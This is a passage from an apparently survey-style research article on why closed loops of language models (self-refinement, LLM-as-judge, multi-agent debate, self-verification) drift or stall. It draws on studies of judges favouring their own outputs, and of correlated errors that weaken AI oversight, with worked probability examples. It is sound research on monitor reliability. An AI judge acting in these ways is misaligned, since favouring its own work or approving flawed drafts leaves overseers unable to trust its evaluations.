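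The table also assumes that the most common answer in the sample is always the one the model finds most likely, which is often false for small samples. If the model writes eight responses, and all answers other than the right one and the leading wrong one differ from each other, the right answer will outnumber the leading wrong one about 36% of the time. One such round would raise the right answer from 35% to 59% and put it in the lead. Luck in the first few rounds can therefore decide which answer wins when the two are close, but it matters much less once one is far ahead.

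He and colleagues checked this assumption by drawing 1,024 responses per round to each of four maths problems. The most common answer to each problem never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% within 50 steps. In a separate test, they trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong.

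The runaway growth in the table also depends on the assumption that the penalty's reference point resets each round, so the penalty measures only how far the model has moved since that round began. If developers measured the distance from the original model instead, the best update would be the same every round, and with β = 1 the wrong answer would stop at 64%. A fixed reference is only a partial safeguard, because a very small β makes the penalty so weak that the model can still collapse almost completely.

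### Loops that select without training

Self-refinement doesn't change the model's weights, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. The closest equivalent is a loop in which the model writes several drafts and keeps the one it rates highest, as in the eight-draft example or Huang and colleagues' selection from 50 responses. Selection can do as much harm as training. Picking the most likely of eight answers produced the wrong one 98% of the time, about the same as four rounds of training.

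But selection changes only what the loop passes on. If someone asks the model the question in a new context, it still has a 35% chance of giving the right answer, whereas the trained model almost never gives it. Putting a selected draft into the next prompt probably makes similar drafts more likely, but there is no reason to expect their odds to grow by a constant factor each round.

The judge's verdict can also differ from the likelihood the generator assigns to a draft, because the judge works from a different prompt that includes the finished draft. A model might write that 17 × 24 is 418, then get 408 when told to check the multiplication. If checking is easier than producing in this way, a judge with the same weights can correct the generator instead of agreeing with it.

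Picking the most likely string and taking a majority vote can favour different answers, because a vote counts all the phrasings of an answer together. A designer could therefore turn a harmful loop into a helpful one by switching rules, without changing the model.

So the analogy suggests which way a loop will drift, but not how fast. There is some evidence that fixed-weight loops do drift that way. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation with nine models, in which revision pulled the text toward the reviser's own habits and improved fluency and style more reliably than faithfulness to the source. Whether judges cause this kind of drift depends on whether they prefer likely text. Researchers have tested this by investigating why models favour their own work.

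### Recognition or familiarity

An early explanation was that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare their own news summaries with those written by each other and by people. All three favoured their own, and GPT-4 could identify its own with 73.5% accuracy. The paper uses "recognise" to mean that a model can distinguish its text from other text, whether or not it has any notion of itself.

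Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both exceeded 90% accuracy, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with that accuracy. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing lengths or counting vowels, showed the same relationship. In another test, the researchers put false author labels on the summaries. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary carried their own name, but on the other the labels had no clear effect. The researchers accept that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

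A rival explanation fits the sharpening theory better. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed that judges favour familiar text, which includes their own. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well. For example, if the model gives every token in the text a probability of 25%, the perplexity is 4.

The data came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared responses from two models. When people preferred GPT-4's response, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other model's response, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. In one comparison of lists of blue items, GPT-4 favoured its own list, which began with a disclaimer that it couldn't see physical objects, while people preferred GPT-3.5's, which started with blue jeans.

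Wataoka and colleagues then tested six open models whose probabilities they could read. Four of them favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. For those four, the preference was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the responses. This is close to the sharpening view's prediction that a judge rewards likely text no matter who wrote it.

However, the evidence has a large gap. Nobody could test the explanation on GPT-4, the most biased judge, because its perplexities weren't available. Later tests on Llama models did find that perplexity affected their judgments more than it affected people's. Of the original six models, four leaned toward low-perplexity text, but one of those four, oasst-pythia-12b, tended to underrate its own responses. Evidently, a model can favor familiar text without favoring its own.

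### How much bias is left after accounting for quality

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right. Strong models write better answers than weak ones, so a strong model judging fairly would often choose its own answer. By 2025, researchers were trying to distinguish this from bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that judges still favoured their own answers on questions they had got wrong. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to reduce the bias on open-ended tasks by addressing response style and the data used in the later stages of training, which suggests that the bias may come from these rather than from self-recognition.

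Restricting the test to the judge's own wrong answers creates another problem, because a model that can't solve a question may also be unable to judge it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a control for this. On problems that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right, the earlier method measures how strongly the judge favours its own wrong answer over the right one. The control replaces the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem and measures again. If the judge favours that answer just as strongly, it is bad at judging the problem and isn't favouring itself.

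Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. On competition maths, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33%, but it was slightly more generous to wrong answers from other models. On the same kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported their own inferior summaries less than those of other models, by 18 to 23 percentage points. (GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this particular result depends on one more model's judgment.)

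Some models did keep a real bias toward their own answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the Qwen2.5 models supported their own wrong answers more than other models' wrong answers. The gap grew with model size, from 3 points for the smallest model tested to 19 for the largest. Larger models get fewer questions wrong, so they have fewer chances to show this bias, but when they are wrong, they may be harder to persuade.

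The control offers limited reassurance about a closed loop, because a wrong draft does the same damage whether the judge accepts it out of favouritism or because it can't tell the draft is wrong. The test also can't rule out a preference for likely text. If several models find the same mistake plausible, a judge that rewards plausible text will support the mistake whichever model made it, and the control will subtract that support as if it were noise. Roytburg and colleagues favour uncertainty as the explanation, since judges' votes were about equally uncertain whether they were judging their own output or another model's. That is consistent with guessing, but also with a shared preference for the same mistakes.

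Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found more bias, using newer models and criteria that a program can check. Twelve judges decided whether responses obeyed instructions such as "no commas" and whether code would pass particular tests. Pombal and colleagues divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed failures from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

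On code, most judges had ratios above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, so its ratio compares two kinds of fairly rare mistake. The ratio stayed between 7 and 15 when Pombal and colleagues compared responses of similar difficulty, which suggests that it was not only due to GPT-5's failures being subtler and harder to spot than other models'. But for the open model GPT-oss-120B, a ratio of 6 fell to about 1 among the hardest responses. On the simpler instructions, the bias was mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

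Pombal and colleagues also compared the two older explanations, familiarity and recognition, using the nine judges with open weights. On code, self-preference persisted among texts of similar perplexity, where it should vanish if familiarity fully explained it. The ratio was still 1.48 in the lowest quarter of perplexities. On medical conversations it was only 1.03, and at higher perplexities the judges' own texts were too rare to give reliable figures. Recognition separated the cases more clearly. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for responses that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. But a judge might be more likely to identify a response as its own if it already rates it highly, in which case the preference would come before the recognition.

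*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a similar result when it tested a different bias, using a judge that compared answers in English and Chinese. Lower perplexity went with a stronger preference, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and the judge still preferred English when the difference in perplexity was the same. Likelihood is therefore one of several influences on a judge. The eight-draft judge that always picks the most likely answer is a useful limiting case, but real judges are less extreme.

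### Whether a better judge is enough

The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning makes a judge less likely to favor its own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* recommends larger judges and step-by-step reasoning. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, notably among the Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning did not make GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 less partial to their own work on the instruction tests.

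Using judges from different developers works better. Pombal and colleagues had five judges from five model families vote on each criterion. On code, this cut the ratio for GPT-5's responses from about 20 to about 4 and significantly reduced it for three of the other four judges. On the instruction tests, the reductions were too small to be sure of.

A panel of judges can't remove mistakes that its members share. Pombal and colleagues looked only at the criteria that every generator had failed, where the only correct verdict was "not met". If the five judges had erred independently, they would have agreed on these criteria no more often than expected by chance. They agreed more often than that on both the code and the instructions, so they were wrongly passing some of the same failures.

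## The view that agents who read one another stop being independent

The usual reason for using a group of agents is that if one makes a mistake, the others can outvote it. According to the third explanation of decline, this protection fails once the agents read one another's work, because they then tend to be right or wrong together.

### What a vote gains from independence

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

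0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote raises accuracy to 78.4%. If they always err together, the extra votes add nothing and accuracy stays at 70%.

Most groups fall somewhere in between. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' correctness, which is 0 if they succeed and fail independently and 1 if they always do so together. The number of effective independent voters, which Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, use to measure groups of three, is

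n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, three agents are worth 1.5 independent voters. A group would have this correlation if its members all copied a single answer on half the questions and worked independently on the rest. Its majority would be right 74.2% of the time, so the group would lose half the benefit of voting. The formula for N agents is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). With ρ at 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 voters and a hundred are worth 1.98, and adding more agents never raises the total above two.

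But a low n_eff doesn't always mean low accuracy. Suppose the three independent agents talk after answering, and anyone in the minority always switches to the majority answer. The majority answer stays the same, so the group is still right 78.4% of the time. But wrong unanimity, the share of questions on which all the agents agree on the same wrong answer, rises from 2.7% to 21.6%. A unanimous answer was right 92.7% of the time before the conversation, but is right only 78.4% of the time afterwards, because every answer is now unanimous.

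If the agents instead adopted the right answer whenever at least one of them had it, they would be right 97.3% of the time. If they adopted the wrong answer whenever at least one of them had it, they would be right 34.3% of the time. They would count as one voter in all of these cases, but their accuracy would depend on which answers spread.

### Why discussion may add nothing on average

Researchers call the usual set-up multi-agent debate, although the agents rarely have to defend a side. They answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) modelled the agents as Bayesian learners and proved that, under a certain condition, each agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its current value.

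An analogy with urns shows why. Several copies of a model each have an urn with seven green balls, which stand for the right answer, and three red balls, which stand for a wrong one. One agent draws a ball at random, announces its colour and puts it back. Every agent then adds a ball of that colour to its own urn, because it has heard one more opinion in favour of that answer.

The announcement is green 70% of the time, which leaves each urn with 8 green balls out of 11. Otherwise each urn has 7 out of 11. The expected share of green balls is

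0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7

which is where it started. The same calculation applies to every later announcement. The agents hear more and more opinions, but these come from the same urns, so on average they only confirm what the urns already contained.

Any particular conversation can still drift a long way. After a very long one, the urns will be mostly red about 9% of the time, and since every urn has the same contents, most of the agents will then be wrong together. A majority vote of a thousand agents would almost certainly be right before the conversation, but it would be right only about 91% of the time afterward, even though each agent's expected belief never changed.

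The theorem assumes that the agents an agent reads believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as it does. This is natural for copies of the same model. When the assumption fails, some agents gain and others lose. If an agent with 7 green balls out of 10 exchanges one announcement with an agent that has 8, the first agent's expected belief rises from 70% to 70.9% and the second's falls from 80% to 79.1%, so the average stays at 75%.

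Choi, Zhu and Li conclude that voting accounts for most of the improvement credited to debate, and report that their experiments support the martingale model. But the urn model leaves out the possibility that a real agent might read an argument and notice that it is wrong.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this to the model. After hearing from its peers, each agent also adds m balls that reflect its own critique of what it has read. If p is its current belief in the right answer, q is the expected share of the critique's balls that are green, and S is the number of balls in the urn afterwards, then

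expected new belief = p + m(q − p) / S

Discussion now helps if q is greater than p, so a critique that is only better than chance may not be enough. In the original urn, with one announced ball and one critique ball, expected belief rises from 70% to 70.8% if the critique favours the right answer 80% of the time, but falls to 69.2% if it does so 60% of the time. The more often an agent is already right, the better the critique has to be to help it.

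The gains also shrink, because each critique ball matters less as the urn fills up. Meanwhile, the agents read increasingly similar text and their votes become more correlated. Liu and colleagues therefore expect accuracy to rise in the first few rounds and then fall. In their experiments with five agents, this happened on three of four sets of maths problems.

They also tried to improve the critique by training small models on pairs of the models' own solutions, often with conflicting answers, and rewarding them for reaching the correct answer. Before this training, a vote on the initial answers of five copies of Qwen3-8B had an average accuracy of 54.2%, and one round of discussion lowered it to 53.6%. With the best version of the training, discussion raised accuracy from 56.7% to 61.6%. The gain was smaller for the two smaller models.

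So the martingale isn't inevitable. But the agents were trained with an answer key. Although they had no key when they talked, their ability to judge one another's arguments came partly from outside the loop.

### Three copies of a model in conversation

Agents that discuss a question for three rounds also get three more chances to think, which might explain any improvement. Batra and colleagues therefore compared discussion with private reflection, in which each agent reconsidered its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others'.

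The study used three open models of eight to ten billion parameters, with three copies of the same model in each group. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and whether to comply with risky requests. About 1,700 had a reference answer. The main runs lasted three rounds, and runs on a smaller set of 600 questions lasted twelve.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
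|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after discussion, compared with a vote on the first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (may be chance) | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity after discussion, compared with private reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Changed answers already settled before the agent wrote any reasoning, in discussion | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| The same, in private reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

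Discussion made the groups slightly more accurate at best, and it made them more likely to be unanimously wrong. This is close to the example where the minority always gives in. When a group started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous within three rounds, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

In the twelve-round runs, on questions where the agents initially disagreed, 94% to 99% of the groups that discussed their answers were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% of the groups that reflected privately. Three agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 effective independent voters after discussion and 1.70 to 2.10 after private reflection. Putting these figures back into the formula gives a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 after discussion and 0.21 to 0.38 after reflection.

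Even agents that reflected privately weren't fully independent, because copies of one model make many of the same mistakes. But the agents lost most of their remaining independence only when they could read one another.

To see when agents change their minds, Batra and colleagues also took responses in which an agent had changed its answer and made the agent answer immediately after reading its peers, before writing any reasoning. In discussion, about half to two-thirds of these forced answers matched the agent's eventual answer, far more than in reflection. Much of the reasoning in a transcript may therefore elaborate on a choice the agent had already made.

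Another result suggests that the agents were responding to arguments rather than copying blindly. The odds that Qwen would prefer a peer's answer to its own rose by a factor of about 1.8 when it saw only the peer's final answer, and by about 3.7 when it saw only the peer's reasoning. A model might well recognise a correct argument as soon as it reads one, but a plausible wrong argument can also persuade it, especially if it is a copy of the model that wrote the argument.

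The stated author of a message also affected the agents' answers. When the researchers relabelled a peer's response as the agent's own earlier response, without changing its text, the odds in favour of the answer it contained rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. Telling an agent that a peer had a good or bad track record had a larger effect than describing the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public. In a real system, track-record labels could help if they were accurate, but a closed loop has no independent way to verify them.

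### How groups lose correct answers

A vote can only select an answer that at least one agent still gives. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether discussion removes correct answers from a group in *The Cost of Consensus*. They ran teams of ten copies of a model for three rounds. In one condition, each agent read its nine peers' responses, and in another, each revised its own answer alone. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which contains school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and from five difficult subjects in the multiple-choice test MMLU.

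The table gives each team's coverage in the final round, where one right answer among the ten agents is enough.

| Questions | Model | Coverage after discussion | Coverage after revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 70.3% |
| Maths | Ministral-3-8B | 53.0% | 67.0% |
| Maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 54.7% |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 87.7% |
| Multiple choice | Ministral-3-8B | 81.0% | 88.0% |
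| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 89.3% |

In every case, discussion left fewer questions with a correct answer. The paper gives a second figure, 65.7%, for Qwen revising alone on the maths problems, which would reduce that gap to about one point.

The gaps on multiple-choice questions need some caution, since disagreement alone can give a team high coverage. Ten agents guessing at random among four options would include the right one 94% of the time. The maths problems are better evidence because guessing is very unlikely to solve them. On those problems, discussion raised coverage for Qwen and Llama above its first-round level, but by less than solitary revision did. Ministral's coverage fell from 57% to 53% with discussion and rose to 67% without it.

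Ministral's teams often abandoned correct answers. The maths runs included 100 cases in which a team succeeded when its members revised alone but failed when they talked. In 96 of these cases, at least one agent had the right answer in the first round, and in 56, most of the agents had it. By the last round, agents with a correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses. For Qwen the figure was only 7%, so the problem was partly specific to Ministral. The agents also saw shortened versions of one another's explanations, which may have made good arguments harder to recognise.

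Qwen's results show more clearly how discussion can raise the average agent's accuracy while lowering the group's. On the maths problems, the average agent was right 56.1% of the time after discussion and 54.0% after revising alone. Voting then raised accuracy by 2.7 points, to 58.8%, for the agents that had talked, and by 7.0 points, to 61.0%, for those that had worked alone. Llama showed the same pattern on these problems, although the difference between its final votes could be due to chance.

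Bertalanič and Fortuna included a third condition, in which agents read explanations of unrelated problems. Qwen's teams scored higher on the maths problems with these explanations (63.2%) than with explanations of the problem they were solving (58.8%). The unrelated explanations contained competent arithmetic and may have helped as examples. Even so, this is a poor result for discussion, which also used two to three times as many tokens as solitary revision.

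When each Qwen agent saw only two peers instead of nine, agents still ended up with the previous round's most common answer on the maths problems 69% of the time, compared with 73% when they saw all nine. Some of this agreement must be legitimate, since the most common answer is often right.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a similar loss in teams that mostly combined different models. Across six sets of questions, teams overruled a minority that had the right answer in 13.5% of discussions and adopted such a minority's answer in 5.8%. The imbalance grew with team size. Teams of three overruled a correct minority in 11.4% of discussions and adopted its answer in 7.9%. For teams of seven, the figures were 17.7% and 2.5%.

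We would expect this if agents weigh opinions by how many agents hold them. A lone correct agent in a team of seven faces up to six opponents. If those opponents are copies of one model, or have read one another, they may be repeating a single mistake.

### How confidence grows without evidence

An agent can reasonably become more confident when others agree with it. If it is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and two equally accurate, independent agents give the same answer, its confidence should rise to 92.7%. But it should not count that agreement again in the next round. If it treats the same two peers as two new independent sources, its confidence rises to 98.6%, though it has learned nothing new. By then, its peers may also be agreeing with it because they read its first answer.

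Models do tend to report more confidence as a discussion goes on. Pitre and colleagues asked agents to score their confidence from 0 to 100 in each round. Between the first round and the last, the average score rose by 5.54 points to 93.1 in discussions that ended with the right answer, and by 10.49 points to 89.3 in those that ended with a wrong one. The gap between the two averages therefore shrank from about 8.7 points to 3.8, which made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

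Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since discussions that started with higher scores had less room to rise. The study also had no comparison group that revised in private, so it can't show that reading other agents caused the increase.

Bertalanič and Fortuna compared agents that revised their answers after discussion with agents that revised alone. Average confidence was about the same in both cases, often above 95%. But discussion reduced the difference in confidence between right and wrong agents for all three models on both sets of questions. For Qwen on the multiple-choice questions, right agents were 4.2 points more confident than wrong ones after revising alone, but only 1.4 points more confident after discussion. This suggests that discussion makes confidence less informative about whether an agent is right, even where it doesn't raise confidence much.

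Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested a larger commercial model, GPT-5.5 Chat. Three copies acted as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, and judged whether a set of documents supported a claim. After the agents had read one another's arguments, an agent's confidence had a correlation of only 0.10 with its correctness, compared with 0.69 with its own confidence in the first round. Verdicts given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than those given with 60% to 70% confidence.

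Ji's panel did get slightly better at giving right verdicts more confidence than wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, the right one had the higher confidence about 54% of the time before the exchange and 61% after it. Even after the exchange, confidence would be a poor basis for deciding which agent to believe or when to stop the discussion.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

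If copies of a model share its mistakes, the obvious remedy is to use different models. Ji tried the easier option of giving the copies different roles, but this only partly worked. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the data. The sceptic was more independent on some tasks. Its errors had a correlation with the advocate's of 0.29 on one set of Wikipedia claims, but 0.98 on another set. Based on the average correlation across all the data, the three roles are equivalent to about 1.3 independent voters.

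Models from different developers should do better, but they also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard's questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

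Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They also found that judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, so the problem of self-preference extends to other developers' models. Mixing model families might therefore add less independence among the strongest models, which are the ones people most want to use.

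Mixing can still help. Pombal and colleagues found that a mixed panel of judges reduced self-preference on code. Batra and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Okawa (2026) in which differences between agents suppress collective bias. Lowering the correlation between three voters from 0.9 to 0.6 also makes them worth 1.4 independent voters instead of 1.1.

Adding different models to a group can make it less accurate if the added models are weaker. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, all independently. The majority is right only 79.2% of the time, so the group would do better to use its best member's answer. An answer key would show which member that is, but agents in a closed loop don't have one. They have to guess, and their stated confidence is a poor guide.

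Mixing different models also addresses only the mistakes that agents share before they exchange messages. The models can still copy one another afterwards, and the mostly mixed teams that Pitre and colleagues studied overruled correct minorities more than twice as often as they followed those minorities. Anyone using several models to get independent answers should probably collect those answers before the models see each other's.

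### When discussion helps

The best argument for discussion is that a majority vote doesn't take the agents' reasoning into account. If one agent has found a valid proof and two have made the same mistake, the wrong answer wins the vote. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose discussion among judges because a majority vote can fail even when individual agents are right.

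Discussion sometimes helps agents reach the right answer. The agents that Liu and colleagues trained gained several points from it, and two of the three models that Batra and colleagues tested scored about one point higher with discussion than with a vote. In that experiment, private reflection made Llama less accurate, so discussion compared well with reflection for that model.

Pitre and colleagues report the most favourable figures. In 20.7% of their discussions, the initial majority was wrong and the final answer was right, while the reverse happened in only 3.6%. But a correct minority won the others over in only 5.8% of discussions, so in most of these recoveries the right answer must have appeared later. Another agent's argument could have prompted it, but so could more time to think or, in some runs, documents the agents could search.

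On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, access to retrieved text cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven had no significant effect. Discussion is useful when agents hold different documents, because each can tell the others something they don't know. When all of them have read the same material, discussion can still draw attention to a detail that someone missed. This seems to have been uncommon in Ji's panel, where the second-round arguments were usually very close in meaning to what the agents had written in the first.

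Ji's overall accuracy figures show that the choice of single agent for comparison can easily make discussion look better than it is. The GPT-5.5 panel beat a single agent by 8.5 points on one set of claims and lost by 4.4 on another, but the single agent was GPT-5 mini, a smaller model. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single agent instead, the panel's 8.5-point advantage became a 1.3-point deficit.

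Most of the models in these experiments were small. The two studies with a private-revision control used models of about seven to ten billion parameters, and far larger ones might be better at spotting a bad argument or standing by a good one. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran one preliminary test with a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen on the maths problems. Its agents never abandoned a correct answer in the final round, but 96.5% of them ended up agreeing. At least one agent was right on 59.9% of the questions, compared with 70.0% when they revised alone, and the team's vote was still less accurate, at 58.6% compared with 63.0%.

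## The view that loops improve where checking is easier than producing

Checking a completed sudoku takes about a minute, while solving one can take an hour. If a language model is also better at recognising good work than at producing it, it can improve its answers without outside help by writing several drafts and keeping the best. People who take this view accept that many closed loops get worse, but they blame bad judging. They expect a loop to keep improving as long as its judge can tell better drafts from worse ones.

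*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) attributes stalled loops to the verifier, a judge that looks for errors. The verifier gives the drafts higher and higher scores while accuracy stays flat, and its comments are too general for the generator to use. Chen and colleagues see the same bottleneck throughout the research they surveyed. Training a model on its own output works in maths and code, where answers can be checked, but makes the model worse where they can't.

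### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the advantage of checking over producing the generation-verification gap. To measure it, they collect a model's answers, have a judge score them, discard the ones with low scores and compare the accuracy of the rest with that of the full set:

gap = accuracy of the answers the judge keeps − accuracy of all the answers

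When one model plays both roles, the gap is what it can gain by filtering its own work.

Suppose a generator is right 30% of the time and writes eight independent drafts. A judge approves or rejects each one, and the loop returns a random approved draft, or a random rejected one if the judge approves none. This judge approves 80% of right drafts (its hit rate) and 20% of wrong ones (its false-alarm rate). The chance that an approved draft is right is

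0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63.2%

so the gap is about 33 points. The judge rejects all eight drafts about 2% of the time, which brings the accuracy of the selected answer down to 62.0%. Other judges would do better or worse with the same drafts:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Selected answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 94.2% |
| 80% | 20% | 62.0% |
| 80% | 60% | 36.4% |
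| 50% | 50% | 30.0% |
| 40% | 60% | 22.3% |

A judge that chooses no better than chance leaves accuracy at 30%, even though at least one of the eight drafts is right 94.2% of the time. A judge that picks wrong drafts more often than chance makes the loop less accurate than it would be with no judge.

A judge's approval multiplies the odds that a draft is right by the judge's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate. For the 80/20 judge this ratio is 4, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into 12 to 7. Writing more drafts can't make up for a low ratio. With a thousand drafts, at least one would almost certainly be right, but this judge's choice would still be right only 63.2% of the time, because it would also approve more of the mistakes.

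Repeating the process looks more promising. If developers trained the generator until it matched the approved drafts, it would be right 63.2% of the time. A second round with the same judge would raise that to 87.3%, and a third to 96.5%. This is the strongest version of the optimists' case, and it depends on the judge remaining equally accurate while the drafts improve.

### Which models can check which tasks

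Song and colleagues tested this with Qwen, Llama and Yi models, sampling 128 answers per question. On school maths problems, the smallest models had almost no gap, or a negative one, even though they answered some questions correctly. Larger models did better, and with some methods of judging, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the computation used to train the model.

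On trivia questions, the gap was under one point for every Qwen2 model tested, including the largest, which answered 41% of the questions correctly. This makes sense because recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes the same knowledge as giving it. A model that lacks the fact has nothing to check an answer against, as the closure view also predicts.

On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, only the largest models, with about 70 billion parameters, gained substantially from having their answers filtered. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised that by 17 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. Checking a sudoku is easy in principle, but a particular model may be unable to do it, so the mathematical difficulty of a task doesn't determine whether that model can improve at it.

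Repeating the loop helped less than hoped. When Song and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 models on answers the models themselves had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for all model sizes. Some of the early improvement in the smaller models came only from learning the required answer format. The models also became more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to find the right answer at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge may be failing to recognise rare correct answers. If so, a loop can lose some of these answers even while it improves on average.

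A gap might close because better generators make subtler mistakes. When Song and colleagues paired different models, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it. A loop that trains only its generator may therefore start producing mistakes too subtle for its judge to catch. Combining several ways of judging can help a little. For Qwen2-72B on school maths, three methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points separately, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

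### Solving Olympiad problems with a self-checking model

The best evidence for a nearly closed loop comes from mathematical proof. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires full proofs. A model writes a solution, reviews it and tries to improve it. The same model, acting as verifier, is then told to check each step and report errors without fixing them, separating errors that break the argument from steps that only need more justification. The model revises the solution using this report, and the cycle repeats. The loop accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times.

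With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest. MathArena, which tests models on maths contests, had already tested these models without the loop. Each model wrote 32 solutions and chose its best one, and they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. This baseline also used the model as a judge, so using criticism to revise drafts was evidently much more effective than picking from finished ones.

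The verifier received only the problem and the proposed solution. It had no reference solution, no web search, no code and no special training, so the loop was closed while it ran. People wrote the prompts and, in the first experiments, gave Gemini hints for two of the problems, such as to try mathematical induction. Later runs solved both without hints, using more computation.

How much of the gain came from checking is less clear. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it almost always used them all on its first attempt. Asking it to review its work gave it another 32,768 tokens, and Huang and Yang saw the solutions improve noticeably at that stage, before the verifier had looked at them. They didn't measure the verifier's error rates, but they report that in their experience it seldom missed a serious error.

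Requiring five passes makes sense if the judge's mistakes are partly random. Suppose the 80/20 judge checks each draft five times and errs independently each time. A right draft passes all five checks 33% of the time and a wrong one 0.03% of the time, so an accepted draft is right 99.8% of the time. The drawback is that the judge rejects all eight drafts 44% of the time. But suppose a tenth of the wrong drafts contain a flaw that the judge never notices, so they pass as often as right ones. Then accepted drafts are right only 81% of the time, and more checks by the same judge would not raise that figure.

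All three models failed on the sixth problem. Gemini's attempt falsely assumed that every tile in a grid must lie entirely on one side or the other of certain uncovered squares, and the rest of its proof depended on that assumption. The loop did better on a university contest held after Huang and Yang published their code. MathArena ran it with Gemini, and it scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human contestants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, enough for 92nd.

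### Verifiers that learned from experts

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) found that models trained to reach correct final answers often called invalid proofs valid, even when the flaws were obvious. They concluded that the generation-verification gap was missing for proofs in ordinary language, and set out to create one by training.

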